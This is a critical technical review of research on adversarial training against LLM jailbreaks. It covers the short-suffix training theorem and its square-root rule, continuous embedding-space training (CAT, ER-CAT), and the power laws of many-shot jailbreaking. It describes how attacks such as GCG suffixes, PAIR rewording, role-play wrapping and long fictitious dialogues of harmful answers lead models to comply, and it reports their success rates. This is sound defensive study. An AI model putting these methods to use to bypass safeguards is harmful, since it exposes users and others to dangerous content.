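The most direct attempt to apply the regression model to language models is *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, by Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025). They claim that to make a model resist adversarial suffixes of length $M$, a developer only has to train it on suffixes whose length is proportional to $\sqrt{M}$, so if attackers make their suffixes four times longer, the developer has to double the length used in training.

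Training on short suffixes would save computing time. Adversarial training searches for new suffixes throughout, and the search takes longer for longer suffixes. Fu and colleagues needed 12 to 14 hours to train a model on 20-token suffixes and 18 to 20 hours on 50-token ones. At that rate, 120-token suffixes would take around 35 hours.

They support the claim with a theorem about linear attention and experiments on language models. The experiments show that training on short suffixes helps against long ones, but the theorem explains this much less well than it seems to.

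### A limited attack on the regression model

The prompt starts with $N$ clean demonstrations, and the attacker adds $M$ more before the query. The added demonstrations have correct labels, but the attacker can move each of their inputs by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$ to make the squared error as large as possible. Anwar and colleagues put no limit on the changes, but Fu and colleagues think a limit is more realistic because each token of a real suffix has to come from a finite vocabulary.

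The trained layer's answer is again a weighted sum of labels, now over all $N+M$ demonstrations:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{N+M}\sum_{i=1}^{N+M} y_i\, x_i^\top W x_q$$

Moving input $i$ by $\delta_i$ changes the answer by $y_i\,\delta_i^\top W x_q/(N+M)$. The attacker does best by moving every added input as far as possible along the direction of $W x_q$, forwards or backwards depending on the label, so that all the changes add up. Together they move the answer by

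$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\lVert W x_q\rVert}{N+M}\sum_{\text{added}} |y_i|$$

This push grows with the share of demonstrations that the attacker controls and with the size of $W$.

In adversarial training, each prompt contains $M_{\text{train}}$ altered demonstrations, and the layer learns to reduce its error under the worst attack. Fu and colleagues found this problem too hard to solve directly, so they minimised an upper bound on the error, which they call a surrogate loss. It separates the error into a clean part and three parts caused by the attack, and bounds each of them. With suitable starting weights, two of the attack parts stay at zero throughout training, which leaves

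$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y}_{\text{clean}} - y_q)^2\big] + 2\varepsilon^2\psi(M_{\text{train}})\,\mathbb{E}\lVert W x_q\rVert^2, \qquad \psi(M) = \frac{M^2\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{(N+M)^2}$$

where $y_q$ is the right answer and $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The first term is the ordinary training loss, apart from a constant factor. The second is a penalty on large weights, like the one in ridge regression, and it is the only trace of the attacker that remains.

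Fu and colleagues prove that gradient flow on this loss converges to

$$W = \big(\Gamma(M_{\text{train}})\Lambda + \varepsilon^2\psi(M_{\text{train}}) I\big)^{-1}\Lambda, \qquad \Gamma(M) = \Big(1+\frac{1}{N+M}\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N+M}I$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, this reduces to the solution Zhang and colleagues found for ordinary training. Otherwise the added multiple of the identity shrinks $W$, especially in directions where the inputs vary little. Kumano's robust classifier has a similar term.

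### Where the square root comes from

The main theorem bounds the error of a layer that meets $M_{\text{train}}$ altered demonstrations in training and $M_{\text{test}}$ in an attack:

$$\text{error} \le 2\operatorname{tr}\Big[\Lambda^3\big(\Gamma_{\text{test}}\Lambda + \varepsilon^2\psi_{\text{test}}I\big)\big(\Gamma_{\text{train}}\Lambda + \varepsilon^2\psi_{\text{train}}I\big)^{-2} + \Lambda\Big]$$

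The error here is half the squared error, averaged over prompts. To simplify the bound, Fu and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ and that neither suffix is longer than a fixed multiple of $N$. The bound then becomes

$$O(d) + O\Big(\frac{d^2}{N}\Big) + O\Big(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\Big)$$

where $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times". The last fraction is the fourth power of $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, the ratio that gives the paper its rule.

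The penalty on the weights grows roughly with the square of $M_{\text{train}}$, so once the penalty dominates, doubling the training length makes $W$ about four times smaller. Doubling the attack length only doubles the attacker's push. A developer can therefore keep the push constant by increasing the training length in proportion to the square root of the attack length.

However, $W$ multiplies the clean demonstrations as well as the altered ones. The layer therefore resists the altered demonstrations by responding less to the whole prompt, rather than by learning to recognise an attack.

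### A layer that ignores its prompt does better

Suppose the inputs have 20 dimensions and vary equally in all of them, with variance 1. Let there be 100 clean demonstrations and set $\varepsilon^2 = 20$, so that the attacker can move an input by about its own typical length. $W$ is then a single number times the identity matrix. For $M_{\text{train}} = 20$, the two parts of the penalised inverse are $1 + 21/120 = 1.175$ and $400 \cdot (20/120)^2 = 11.11$, so $W = 1/12.29 = 0.081$. For an attack with $M_{\text{test}} = 100$, the corresponding sum is $1.105 + 100 = 101.1$, and the bound is

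$$2 \cdot 20 \cdot \Big(\frac{101.1}{12.29^2} + 1\Big) \approx 67$$

The table gives the results for other training lengths, with 100 altered demonstrations in every attack. The actual errors follow from the formulas for the layer's answer and the attacker's push.

| Altered demonstrations in training | $W$ | Bound on error under attack | Actual error under attack | Error on a clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
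| 0 | 0.83 | 2,802 | 470 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 951 | 180 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 240 | 60 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.081 | 67 | 22 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 40 | 11 | 9.8 |
| Layer that always answers 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Training on 20 altered demonstrations lowers the bound from about 2,802 to about 67, which is still well above the error of a layer that outputs zero for every prompt. That layer has an error of only 10, because the labels have a variance of 20 and no attack can change its output. The bound can't fall below 40 at any training length, because its last term alone contributes 40.

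The same problem arises for any covariance matrix $\Lambda$. The bound is always above $2\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$, while a layer that outputs zero for every prompt has an error of $\frac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that an adversarially trained layer does better than one that learns nothing from its prompt.

The loose bound matters in this example because the layer itself performs poorly. Training on 20 altered demonstrations reduces the actual error under attack from about 470 to 22, which is still more than twice the error of always answering zero. It also raises the error on clean prompts from 1.7 to 8.5. Even with a very long clean prompt, the layer's answer is about 8% of the correct value.

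A better surrogate loss would not help, because with 20 altered demonstrations in the prompt, no choice of $W$ has a lower worst-case error than $W = 0$, at which the linear layer ignores the prompt. Increasing $W$ slightly from zero lowers the error at a rate of 20 by moving the answer towards the right one, but also raises it at a rate of about 43 by giving the attacker more influence. The GPT-2-style models that Anwar and colleagues trained on altered inputs kept almost all their accuracy on clean prompts, so they must have learned a defence that the theorem does not describe.

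### Longer prompts remove the square root

The paper's rule mentions only the two suffix lengths, so the factor $N^2$ in the simplified bound is easy to overlook. With $N$ fixed at 100, the rule works reasonably well in the example. Training on 10 altered demonstrations and attacking with 25 gives a bound of 74. Doubling the training length to 20 and quadrupling the attack length to 100 gives 67.

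But Fu and colleagues assume that the suffix is at most a fixed multiple of the clean prompt's length, so studying much longer attacks requires a larger $N$ as well. Suppose both $N$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ grow 100-fold, to 10,000 each. Under the square-root rule, the training length grows tenfold, from 20 to 200, but the bound rises from 67 to about 3,060. Keeping the bound at 67 requires a training length of about 2,000, which is 100 times the original, so the training length must grow in proportion to the attack length rather than its square root.

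This happens because the attacker's influence depends on the share of demonstrations that are altered, as it did in Anwar and colleagues' experiments. The square-root rule therefore holds only for a limited range of suffix lengths with a fixed clean prompt, and does not describe how training should scale when the prompt and suffix both get longer.

### From altered demonstrations to adversarial suffixes

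In their conference slides, Fu and colleagues describe the result as a bound for "adversarially trained LLMs". The theorem covers one layer of linear attention trained on regression, so its relevance to language models depends on three analogies.

Fu and colleagues compare the tokens in a text to the demonstrations in a regression prompt. They represent each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. This vector corresponds to a demonstration's input, and the next token corresponds to its label. But the demonstrations in a regression prompt all follow one hidden rule, and a harmful request is not a list of examples. The regression attacker also changes inputs without changing the labels, whereas changing a token in a text also changes the "label" of the token before it.

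The linear layer also ignores the order of its demonstrations, so nothing in the theorem is specific to suffixes.

Another analogy compares choosing a token with moving an input. Replacing a padding token (a filler with no content) with any other token moves the one-hot vector by exactly $\sqrt{2}$, so the limit on how far the regression attacker can move an input has a natural counterpart in text. The sizes are also comparable, because a one-hot vector has length 1 and the regression attacker can move an input by about its own length. However, the regression attacker can move an input in any direction, including straight along the query. This extra freedom would make a guarantee conservative but not wrong, so this is the best of the three analogies.

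Developers train both the regression model and the chatbot on the worst inputs that a search can find. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their regression attack is untargeted, which means that any large error counts as a success. A suffix attack tries to produce a specific harmful answer, so it fails if the chatbot produces gibberish.

The regression model and the language model also differ in how much the right answer depends on the prompt. The regression model's linear layer can't find the answer without using the demonstrations. A language model can refuse in the same words whatever the suffix contains, so it can ignore the suffix and still respond correctly. The linear layer also has no counterpart to a chat model's refusal direction.

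The assumption about length also fits language models poorly. The clean prompt corresponds to the harmful request. Fu and colleagues' example of such a request has eight words, while they test suffixes of up to 120 tokens. In the regression formula, the attacker's influence depends on $M/(N+M)$, which levels off once the suffix is much longer than the rest of the prompt. The theory gives a square-root rule only when the suffix is not too long, and many of the experiments fall outside that range.

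### Tests on five language models

Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, all chat or instruction models. They found the training suffixes with GCG, a search method that uses the model's gradients to choose tokens. They trained each model in six separate runs, one each for suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. Each run lasted 125 steps and changed only the query and key matrices of the attention layers, through small added matrices. Each step trained the model to refuse 8 requests with adversarial suffixes, using one of four stock sentences, and to answer 56 ordinary instructions normally.

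The researchers tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests with adversarial suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. They generated the suffixes with five attacks, including GCG with a longer search than in training. The model gave ten answers to each attacked request. The test was strict, since an attack counted as successful if a judge model classified any of the ten as harmful.

Fu and colleagues report that training on 20-token suffixes lowered the attack success rate by at least 30 percentage points in every setting, including attacks with suffixes six times longer than any in training. On Mistral-7B, the GCG attack succeeded on 6–11% of requests after this training, compared with 20–28% for Circuit Breakers, an existing defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content. On Llama-3-8B the two defences did about equally well.

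Fu and colleagues link their results to the theory through a correlation. For each model and attack, they plotted the success rate against $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ for all 48 combinations of training and attack length. When the attack was GCG, which was also used in training, the correlation was above 0.7 for all five models.

The correlation was less consistent for attacks not used in training. Against GCQ, it was about 0.7 for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but zero for Llama-3-8B. Against BEAST, it was 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.26 for Llama-3-8B. Against AmpleGCG and AutoDAN, most models showed little or no positive correlation, and Qwen2.5-7B showed a negative one for AmpleGCG (−0.24). Fu and colleagues explain that training had reduced the success of these last two attacks almost to zero in most cases, which left nothing for the ratio to predict. This explanation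 is fair, but it means that these results cannot support the rule.

They also trained Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on suffixes from BEAST instead of GCG. When they attacked these models with GCG, the correlation was again strong, at 0.91 and 0.88, so the pattern does not depend on one search method. Its statistical significance is harder to judge because the reported significance levels treat the 48 results in each comparison as independent, although they come from only six trained models, each tested at eight attack lengths.

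### Does the square root fit better than other ratios?

A high correlation between the attack success rate and $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ would support the theory only if other plausible formulas fitted worse. Training on longer suffixes should lower the success rate and attacking with longer ones should raise it, so almost any ratio of attack length to training length should correlate with it. Fu and colleagues do not compare their ratio with alternatives.

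Their published results for a larger model, Vicuna-13B, allow a small comparison. This table gives the percentage of GCG attacks that succeeded against it.

| Training | Attack: 5 tokens | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 94 | 99 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| 5-token suffixes | 11 | 19 | 30 | 53 | 55 | 67 | 70 | 68 |
| 20-token suffixes | 12 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

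For the sixteen results after adversarial training, several formulas predict the success rate well.

| Formula | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ | 0.97 |
| $\ln(M_{\text{test}})/M_{\text{train}}$ | 0.97 |
| $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$ | 0.90 |
| $M_{\text{test}}^2/M_{\text{train}}^4$ | 0.85 |
| $1/M_{\text{train}}$ | 0.78 |

The square root fits better than the simple ratio of lengths, but a logarithm fits just as well. If the logarithm were right, resisting long attacks would require much shorter training lengths than the square root implies. The theorem's own expression, with the fourth power, fits worse than the simple ratio, but this is weak evidence against it because a success rate cannot exceed 100% and need not rise in proportion to a squared error. Most importantly, a formula that ignores attack length altogether has a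 correlation of 0.78, so a correlation above 0.7 is not much evidence for a square root. These are only sixteen results from two trained models, and the full sets of 48 might separate the formulas better.

The effect of attack length also differs between rows of the first table in a way that no single ratio explains. After training on 5-token suffixes, long attacks succeeded much more often than short ones, but after training on 20-token suffixes, the success rate fell from 12% to 7% as the attack grew from 5 to 120 tokens. A straight line fitted to all sixteen results predicts a rise of about 16 percentage points over that range.

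Other models behaved similarly. As the GCG attack grew from 5 to 120 tokens, its success rate fell from 11% to 5% on Mistral-7B and from 11% to 1% on Llama-3-8B, both trained on 30-token suffixes. The data look more consistent with a threshold, above which attack length stops mattering, than with a smooth trade-off between training and attack lengths.

The search might account for some of this. GCG replaces one token per step, and Fu and colleagues ran it for 500 steps whatever the length of the suffix. On average, that allows about 100 replacements per token in a 5-token suffix but only about four in a 120-token suffix. A longer suffix can in principle do anything a shorter one can, so a lower success rate at 120 tokens suggests the search did not find the best attack. With a better search, the success rate against these models might rise with length.

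A suffix's length is an imperfect measure of its strength. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) used GCG's default settings to create 1,200 suffixes for a small Google model, Gemma2-2B, and found that they varied in how many harmful requests they worked on. The regression model represents an attack's strength only by the number of altered demonstrations and the distance $\varepsilon$, so it cannot represent these differences.

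### What else could explain the defence

The same training also protected models against jailbreaks that use no adversarial suffix. Before this training, DeepInception, which wraps a harmful request in a role-play story, succeeded on 76% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 89% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced its success rate to zero on Vicuna-7B, and training on 5-token suffixes did the same on Qwen2.5-7B.

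The training worked less well against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. After training on 5-token suffixes, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 53% for Vicuna-7B and from 71% to 20% for Qwen2.5-7B. Longer training suffixes brought little further improvement, and with 50 tokens the rates were 55% and 26%. Fu and colleagues suggest that suffix attacks and other jailbreaks may work by different mechanisms.

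The regression theory does not explain why training on suffixes would help against a role-play story. A simpler explanation is that training the models to refuse made them refuse more readily, whatever form the request took. This might also explain part of the protection against suffixes.

Fu and colleagues compare their trained models with the original ones, but not with models trained on the same refusals with no suffix or a random one. Such models would probably resist long suffixes less well, because training on 20-token suffixes protected Vicuna-13B much better than training on 5-token ones with the same kinds of refusals. But without the comparison, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the adversarial suffixes.

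The results for Circuit Breakers support the same conclusion. That method does not train on adversarial suffixes, so the square-root ratio gives no finite prediction for it. Yet GCG's success rate against the Llama-3-8B version stayed between 3% and 7% at every suffix length. A model can evidently resist long suffixes without training on short ones.

Adversarial training made the models less useful, as measured by Fu and colleagues with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model. The trained models still won close to half or more of the comparisons with Davinci003, but that is an OpenAI model from 2022 and a low standard for models released in 2023 and 2024. AlpacaEval also does not specifically test whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is the side effect one would most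 expect from this training.

Any training on refusals can make a model less useful, so the loss of usefulness may not be the shrinkage that the theory predicts. The language models also remained far more capable than the regression layer, which lost most of its ability to use the prompt. The researchers trained the models' query and key matrices, whose counterpart in the regression model is part of $W$, so they could have checked whether the models' attention layers responded less strongly to the prompt after training, but they report no such measurements.

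No one appears to have independently replicated the square-root rule or published a test of it on newer models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) builds on the same theory but applies it to attacks that change a model's token vectors directly instead of choosing tokens.

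## Adversarial training in the embedding space

Training on short suffixes saves computing time, but a developer still has to search for every suffix token by token. Continuous adversarial training avoids that search. A language model's embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the model replaces every token with its vector before the first layer. The developer keeps the tokens of a harmful request but slightly changes their vectors in whatever direction makes a harmful answer most likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway.

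Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, call their version CAT. For a request with token vectors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and a harmful answer $y$, the attack looks for the changes $\delta_i$ that achieve

$$\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} \log p(y \mid e_1 + \delta_1, \dots, e_n + \delta_n)$$

where the radius $\varepsilon$ limits how far each vector can move. Each training step makes a stock refusal more likely and $y$ less likely. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations, because otherwise the model might learn to refuse everything.

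The attack takes little compute because vectors can move by any amount, so it can follow the gradient directly. A search over tokens can use the gradient only to shortlist replacements, and must then run the model on each candidate. An attack in CAT takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, while one in R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much compute as CAT, according to Xhonneux and colleagues. The difference in money is smaller, roughly tenfold. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) estimate in *MixAT* that training Zephyr-7B costs about 20 dollars with CAT and 192 dollars with R2D2.

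### Why protection against real text is surprising

The altered vectors generally don't match any token, so nobody could produce them by typing. They also stay close to the originals. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to between 5 and 10% of the average length of a token vector, whereas two unrelated vectors of equal length are about 1.4 times that length apart. Unlike a suffix attack, the continuous attack never adds tokens to the request.

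Even so, CAT considerably improved average robustness to token attacks in every model trained with it. The study also included a control that the suffix experiments lacked. Gemma became no more robust when fine-tuned with a variant of CAT that left out the attacks, so the benefit did not come from extra training on refusals alone. Across several Gemma models, the loss under continuous attacks had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG, although the reported significance level implies only four models.

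The protection is much weaker against attacks that reword the request. In tests by Dékány and colleagues, CAT reduced GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70%. Across four models trained with CAT, at least one attack worked on 67.5–92.5% of the 40 requests. They lowered this to 7.5–25% by also rewording some of the training requests before changing their vectors.

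Training on altered vectors does not always help, either. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried it against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. They inserted ten adjustable vectors into or after the hidden instructions. Across six configurations, attacks succeeded in 2.2–7.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text attacks. This method adds vectors instead of moving existing ones, so it is not a direct test of CAT, but any general explanation of why training on continuous attacks works should also cover the cases where it does not help.

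### An embedding matrix in the regression model

Shaopeng Fu and Di Wang offer an explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They add an embedding matrix $A$ to the regression model, so that the attention layer receives $Ax_i$ instead of each input $x_i$. In training, the attacker can move every embedded demonstration by up to $\varepsilon$. In the test, the attacker moves the original inputs of $M$ of the $N$ demonstrations by up to $\rho$. As in the original puzzle, the model is trained on one kind of attack and tested on another.

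As with Fu and colleagues' suffix theorem, the proof replaces the training loss with an upper bound that is easier to minimise. The trained layer again answers with a weighted sum of the labels, but its combined weight matrix is now

$$W = A^\top\big(A\Gamma\Lambda A^\top + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\,\varepsilon^2 I\big)^{-1} A\Lambda$$

where $\Gamma$ is the matrix from the formula for ordinary training. If $\varepsilon$ is zero and $A$ is invertible, the embedding cancels out and $W$ is $\Gamma^{-1}$ again. A larger $\varepsilon$ shrinks $W$, and with it the influence of every demonstration.

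The main theorem uses the singular values of $A$. A matrix stretches space by different factors along different perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values, $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$. With $\sigma_{\min}$ for the smallest, the error under attack is at most

$$O\left(\Big(1 + \frac{M^2\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$$

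(The published bound has $M$ where this one has $M^2$, because the published proof omits a factor of $M$ when it combines the changes to $M$ demonstrations. The correction does not affect the role of $\varepsilon$ or the singular values.) The bound falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, and Fu and Wang conclude that this "clearly explains" why CAT protects language models against attacks made of tokens.

The table compares the bound with the approximate actual errors for an example with 100 demonstrations in 20 dimensions. The variance is 1 in every direction, all the singular values equal 1, and the attacker can move five of the inputs by about their own length. $W$ is then $1/(1.21 + 20\varepsilon^2)$ times the identity matrix. The constants in the bound come from the proof.

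| Radius $\varepsilon$ in training | $W$ | Bound on error under attack | Actual error under attack | Error on a clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 50 | 11.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 27 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 21 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| Layer that always answers 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Training on altered embeddings gives some protection against altered inputs here. With a radius of 0.25, the error under attack falls from 11.0 to 8.3, which is lower than the error from ignoring the prompt. At larger radii the error rises again, but the bound keeps falling because the proof discards a term for how well the layer's answers agree with the right ones. Without that term, any nonzero answer only adds to the bound, so this bound, like the one for suffixes, is lowest for a layer that has learned nothing.

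The protection comes from responding less to the prompt, as in the suffix theorem. Something similar might happen in language models, but it does not explain why training on small changes to token vectors would teach a model to recognise a harmful request behind an unfamiliar string.

### From the bound to a new training term

Xhonneux and colleagues had already found in 2024 that a larger $\varepsilon$ makes models more robust and less useful. A theory published later will almost certainly match that pattern if the theorists knew about it, because they could choose assumptions that produce it. Proposing a new intervention is a harder test, because nobody knows the outcome in advance and a failure would count against the theory. A success is strong evidence only if the same improvement would have been unlikely without the theory's particular ingredient.

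Fu and Wang took this risk. They read the bound as a recommendation for an embedding matrix whose singular values are neither too large nor too small, and added a regularization term (a penalty on some property of the weights) to CAT's loss:

$$\beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)^2$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They call the result ER-CAT.

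The step from the bound to the penalty is reasonable if the average singular value stays fixed, because equal singular values then give the smallest possible sum of fourth powers and the largest possible $\sigma_{\min}$. Without that condition, the bound would be lowest if every singular value were zero, and the embedding would then erase the inputs.

However, under the exact formula for $W$, equal singular values are desirable for a different reason. Suppose half of them are 0.5, half are 1.5, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. Setting them all to 1 reduces the error on clean prompts from 4.8 to 3.9, but reduces the attacker's mean squared effect on the answer by only 5%. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the error on clean prompts again falls, but the attacker's mean squared effect rises by about 20%. In these examples, the penalty mainly makes the model more accurate on clean prompts, and it can make the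 model easier to attack.

### Tests on six language models

Fu and Wang trained six chat or instruction models with CAT and ER-CAT and attacked them with 100 harmful requests. Four attacks added 20-token suffixes to the requests, and two, DeepInception and PAIR, reworded them. The table gives average success rates over five tries for GCG and PAIR, and win rates against Davinci003 on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length. Before either kind of training, the win rates were 64–91%.

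| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 4.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 13.6% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
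| Gemma-2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off between robustness and utility. The trade-off does look favourable for some models. Vicuna's win rate rose 28 points while GCG success rose about 4 points, and Llama-2 became much harder to attack with little loss of win rate. But no model improved in both robustness and utility, since GCG and PAIR succeeded more often wherever the win rate rose. The trade-off was poor for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 16 points of win rate while GCG and PAIR success each fell by only about one point and the success rate of BEAST, another suffix attack, rose from 4.4% to 9.0%.

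A more basic problem is that the two methods differ in the weight they give the safety loss as well as in the penalty. CAT multiplies this loss by 0.5 and ER-CAT by 0.1. The lower weight could by itself make a model more useful and easier to attack, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral. It explains Llama-2 less well, because that model became more robust. Such settings can have large effects. When Fu and Wang changed only the thresholds at which CAT stops optimising its safety loss, Vicuna's win rate rose from 23.6% to 36.7%.

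Fu and Wang do not report a run of ER-CAT with $\beta$ set to zero and everything else unchanged, which would be the obvious check on whether the penalty improves robustness. They varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1.0 on two models and were surprised to find little effect. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG's success rate stayed between 14% and 19%. On Vicuna it was mostly 12–17%, with a jump to 30% at $\beta = 0.6$ that looks like noise. They suggest that their optimizer, AdamW, rescales the gradients and so cancels much of the change in $\beta$. That could be right if the penalty already dominates the updates to the embedding matrix, but the results are equally compatible with the penalty having no effect on robustness.

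They checked that the penalty affects the embedding matrix as intended. During training, the largest singular value fell, the smallest rose and the average changed by less than 2%. They concede that the spread may not have narrowed enough. No experiment links this change to how often attacks succeed. One could narrow the spread to different degrees while holding the other settings fixed, or replace the penalty with an ordinary one that keeps weights small without regard to singular values. If the ordinary penalty protected against attacks just as well, the singular values would not explain the protection.

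Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) also modified CAT, in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. They gave more weight to the training examples on which the model did worst, and kept CAT's attack, optimizer and other settings. On a version of Mistral-7B, the average success rate over four kinds of attack fell from 10.0% to 5.6%. Their method is not based on the regression model, so an improvement on CAT is not enough by itself to support the theory.

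ER-CAT therefore falls short of the fourth level of support, which requires an intervention that works for the reason the theory predicts. The theory led to a new penalty that changed the matrix as planned, but the penalty's effect on robustness has not been measured.

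## How harmful answers grow with the number of demonstrations

During 2023, the longest prompt a language model could read grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million, which made many-shot jailbreaking practical. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues gave models a long fictitious dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another, followed by the request they wanted the model to answer.

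Five demonstrations had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently made it give harmful answers on tasks ranging from insults to violent and deceitful content. For requests about weapons, disinformation and similar subjects, the share of harmful answers was still rising when prompts reached almost 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, around 128 demonstrations were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B give the harmful answers.

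Newer models are also affected. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) used shorter prompts whose demonstrations included adversarially altered images. With 12 demonstrations, the attack success rate rose from 16% to 52% on GPT-5.4 and from 20% to 56% on Gemini 3.5.

### A power law

Success rates are a poor measure when almost every attempt fails, so Anil and colleagues also recorded the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer. Averaged over many requests, the negative logarithm of this probability followed

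$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ demonstrations})\big] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The intercept $C$ sets where the curve starts, the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $K$ is the level it approaches in very long prompts. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and doubling the number of demonstrations halves the quantity when $\alpha$ is 1 but lowers it by only 7% when $\alpha$ is 0.1.

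Anil and colleagues found curves of the same form on six harmless datasets, including trivia and common-sense questions, using the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0. Four categories of harmful request had similar exponents. Swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" changed the intercept but hardly affected the exponent.

They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. That is plausible, since the attack consists of demonstrations. But curves of the same type are weak evidence for a common mechanism when many mechanisms produce them.

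### Why averaging gives an exponent of 1

The regression model predicts a definite exponent. Take one gradient step of size 1, with labels that contain no noise and Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all $d$ directions, with variance 1. The answer is the average of $n$ terms $y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$. Each term equals the right answer on average, but with a variance of $\lVert w\rVert^2\lVert x_q\rVert^2 + (w\cdot x_q)^2$. Averaging $n$ independent terms divides the variance by $n$, so the mean squared error over all queries is

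$$\frac{(d+1)\,\lVert w\rVert^2}{n}$$

In 20 dimensions, with $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 20$, this is 4.2 for 100 demonstrations and 2.1 for 200.

Anil and colleagues derive the same exponent from a toy model closer to a language model, which simplifies the work on task vectors and function vectors. Early layers gather the information in each demonstration into a vector $v_i$ at its last token. One attention head averages these vectors into $h_n$, and the later layers use that average to answer the request. Let $f(h)$ be the probability of a harmful answer given the average $h$, and let the $v_i$ have mean $v$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Expanding $f$ around $v$ gives

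$$\mathbb{E}f(h_n) \approx f(v) + \frac{1}{2n}\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ at $v$. (The published formula omits the factor of ½, which does not affect the exponent.) The first-order term disappears because $h_n$ equals $v$ on average. The success rate therefore approaches its limit as $1/n$, and so does the negative log-probability, provided that the limit is not zero.

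The softmax introduces another $1/n$ term. An attention head always gives some weight to the token that marks the start of the prompt, and that token's share shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of demonstrations grows.

A model that averages independent demonstrations and responds smoothly to the average will have an exponent of 1, whether it runs gradient descent or another algorithm. The rate $d/n$ is also the best possible for the squared error when estimating $d$ unknown numbers from $n$ observations in standard problems. An exponent of 1 in language models would therefore be consistent with the regression model but would not distinguish it from other explanations.

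### The exponents in language models

Anil and colleagues show their fitted exponents only in plots, which allow a rough comparison. For the harmful requests with long answers, the negative log-probabilities lie between about 400 and 560 as the number of demonstrations rises from 1 to 64. If $K$ is zero, even a fall from 560 to 400 over that range would give an exponent of only about 0.08.

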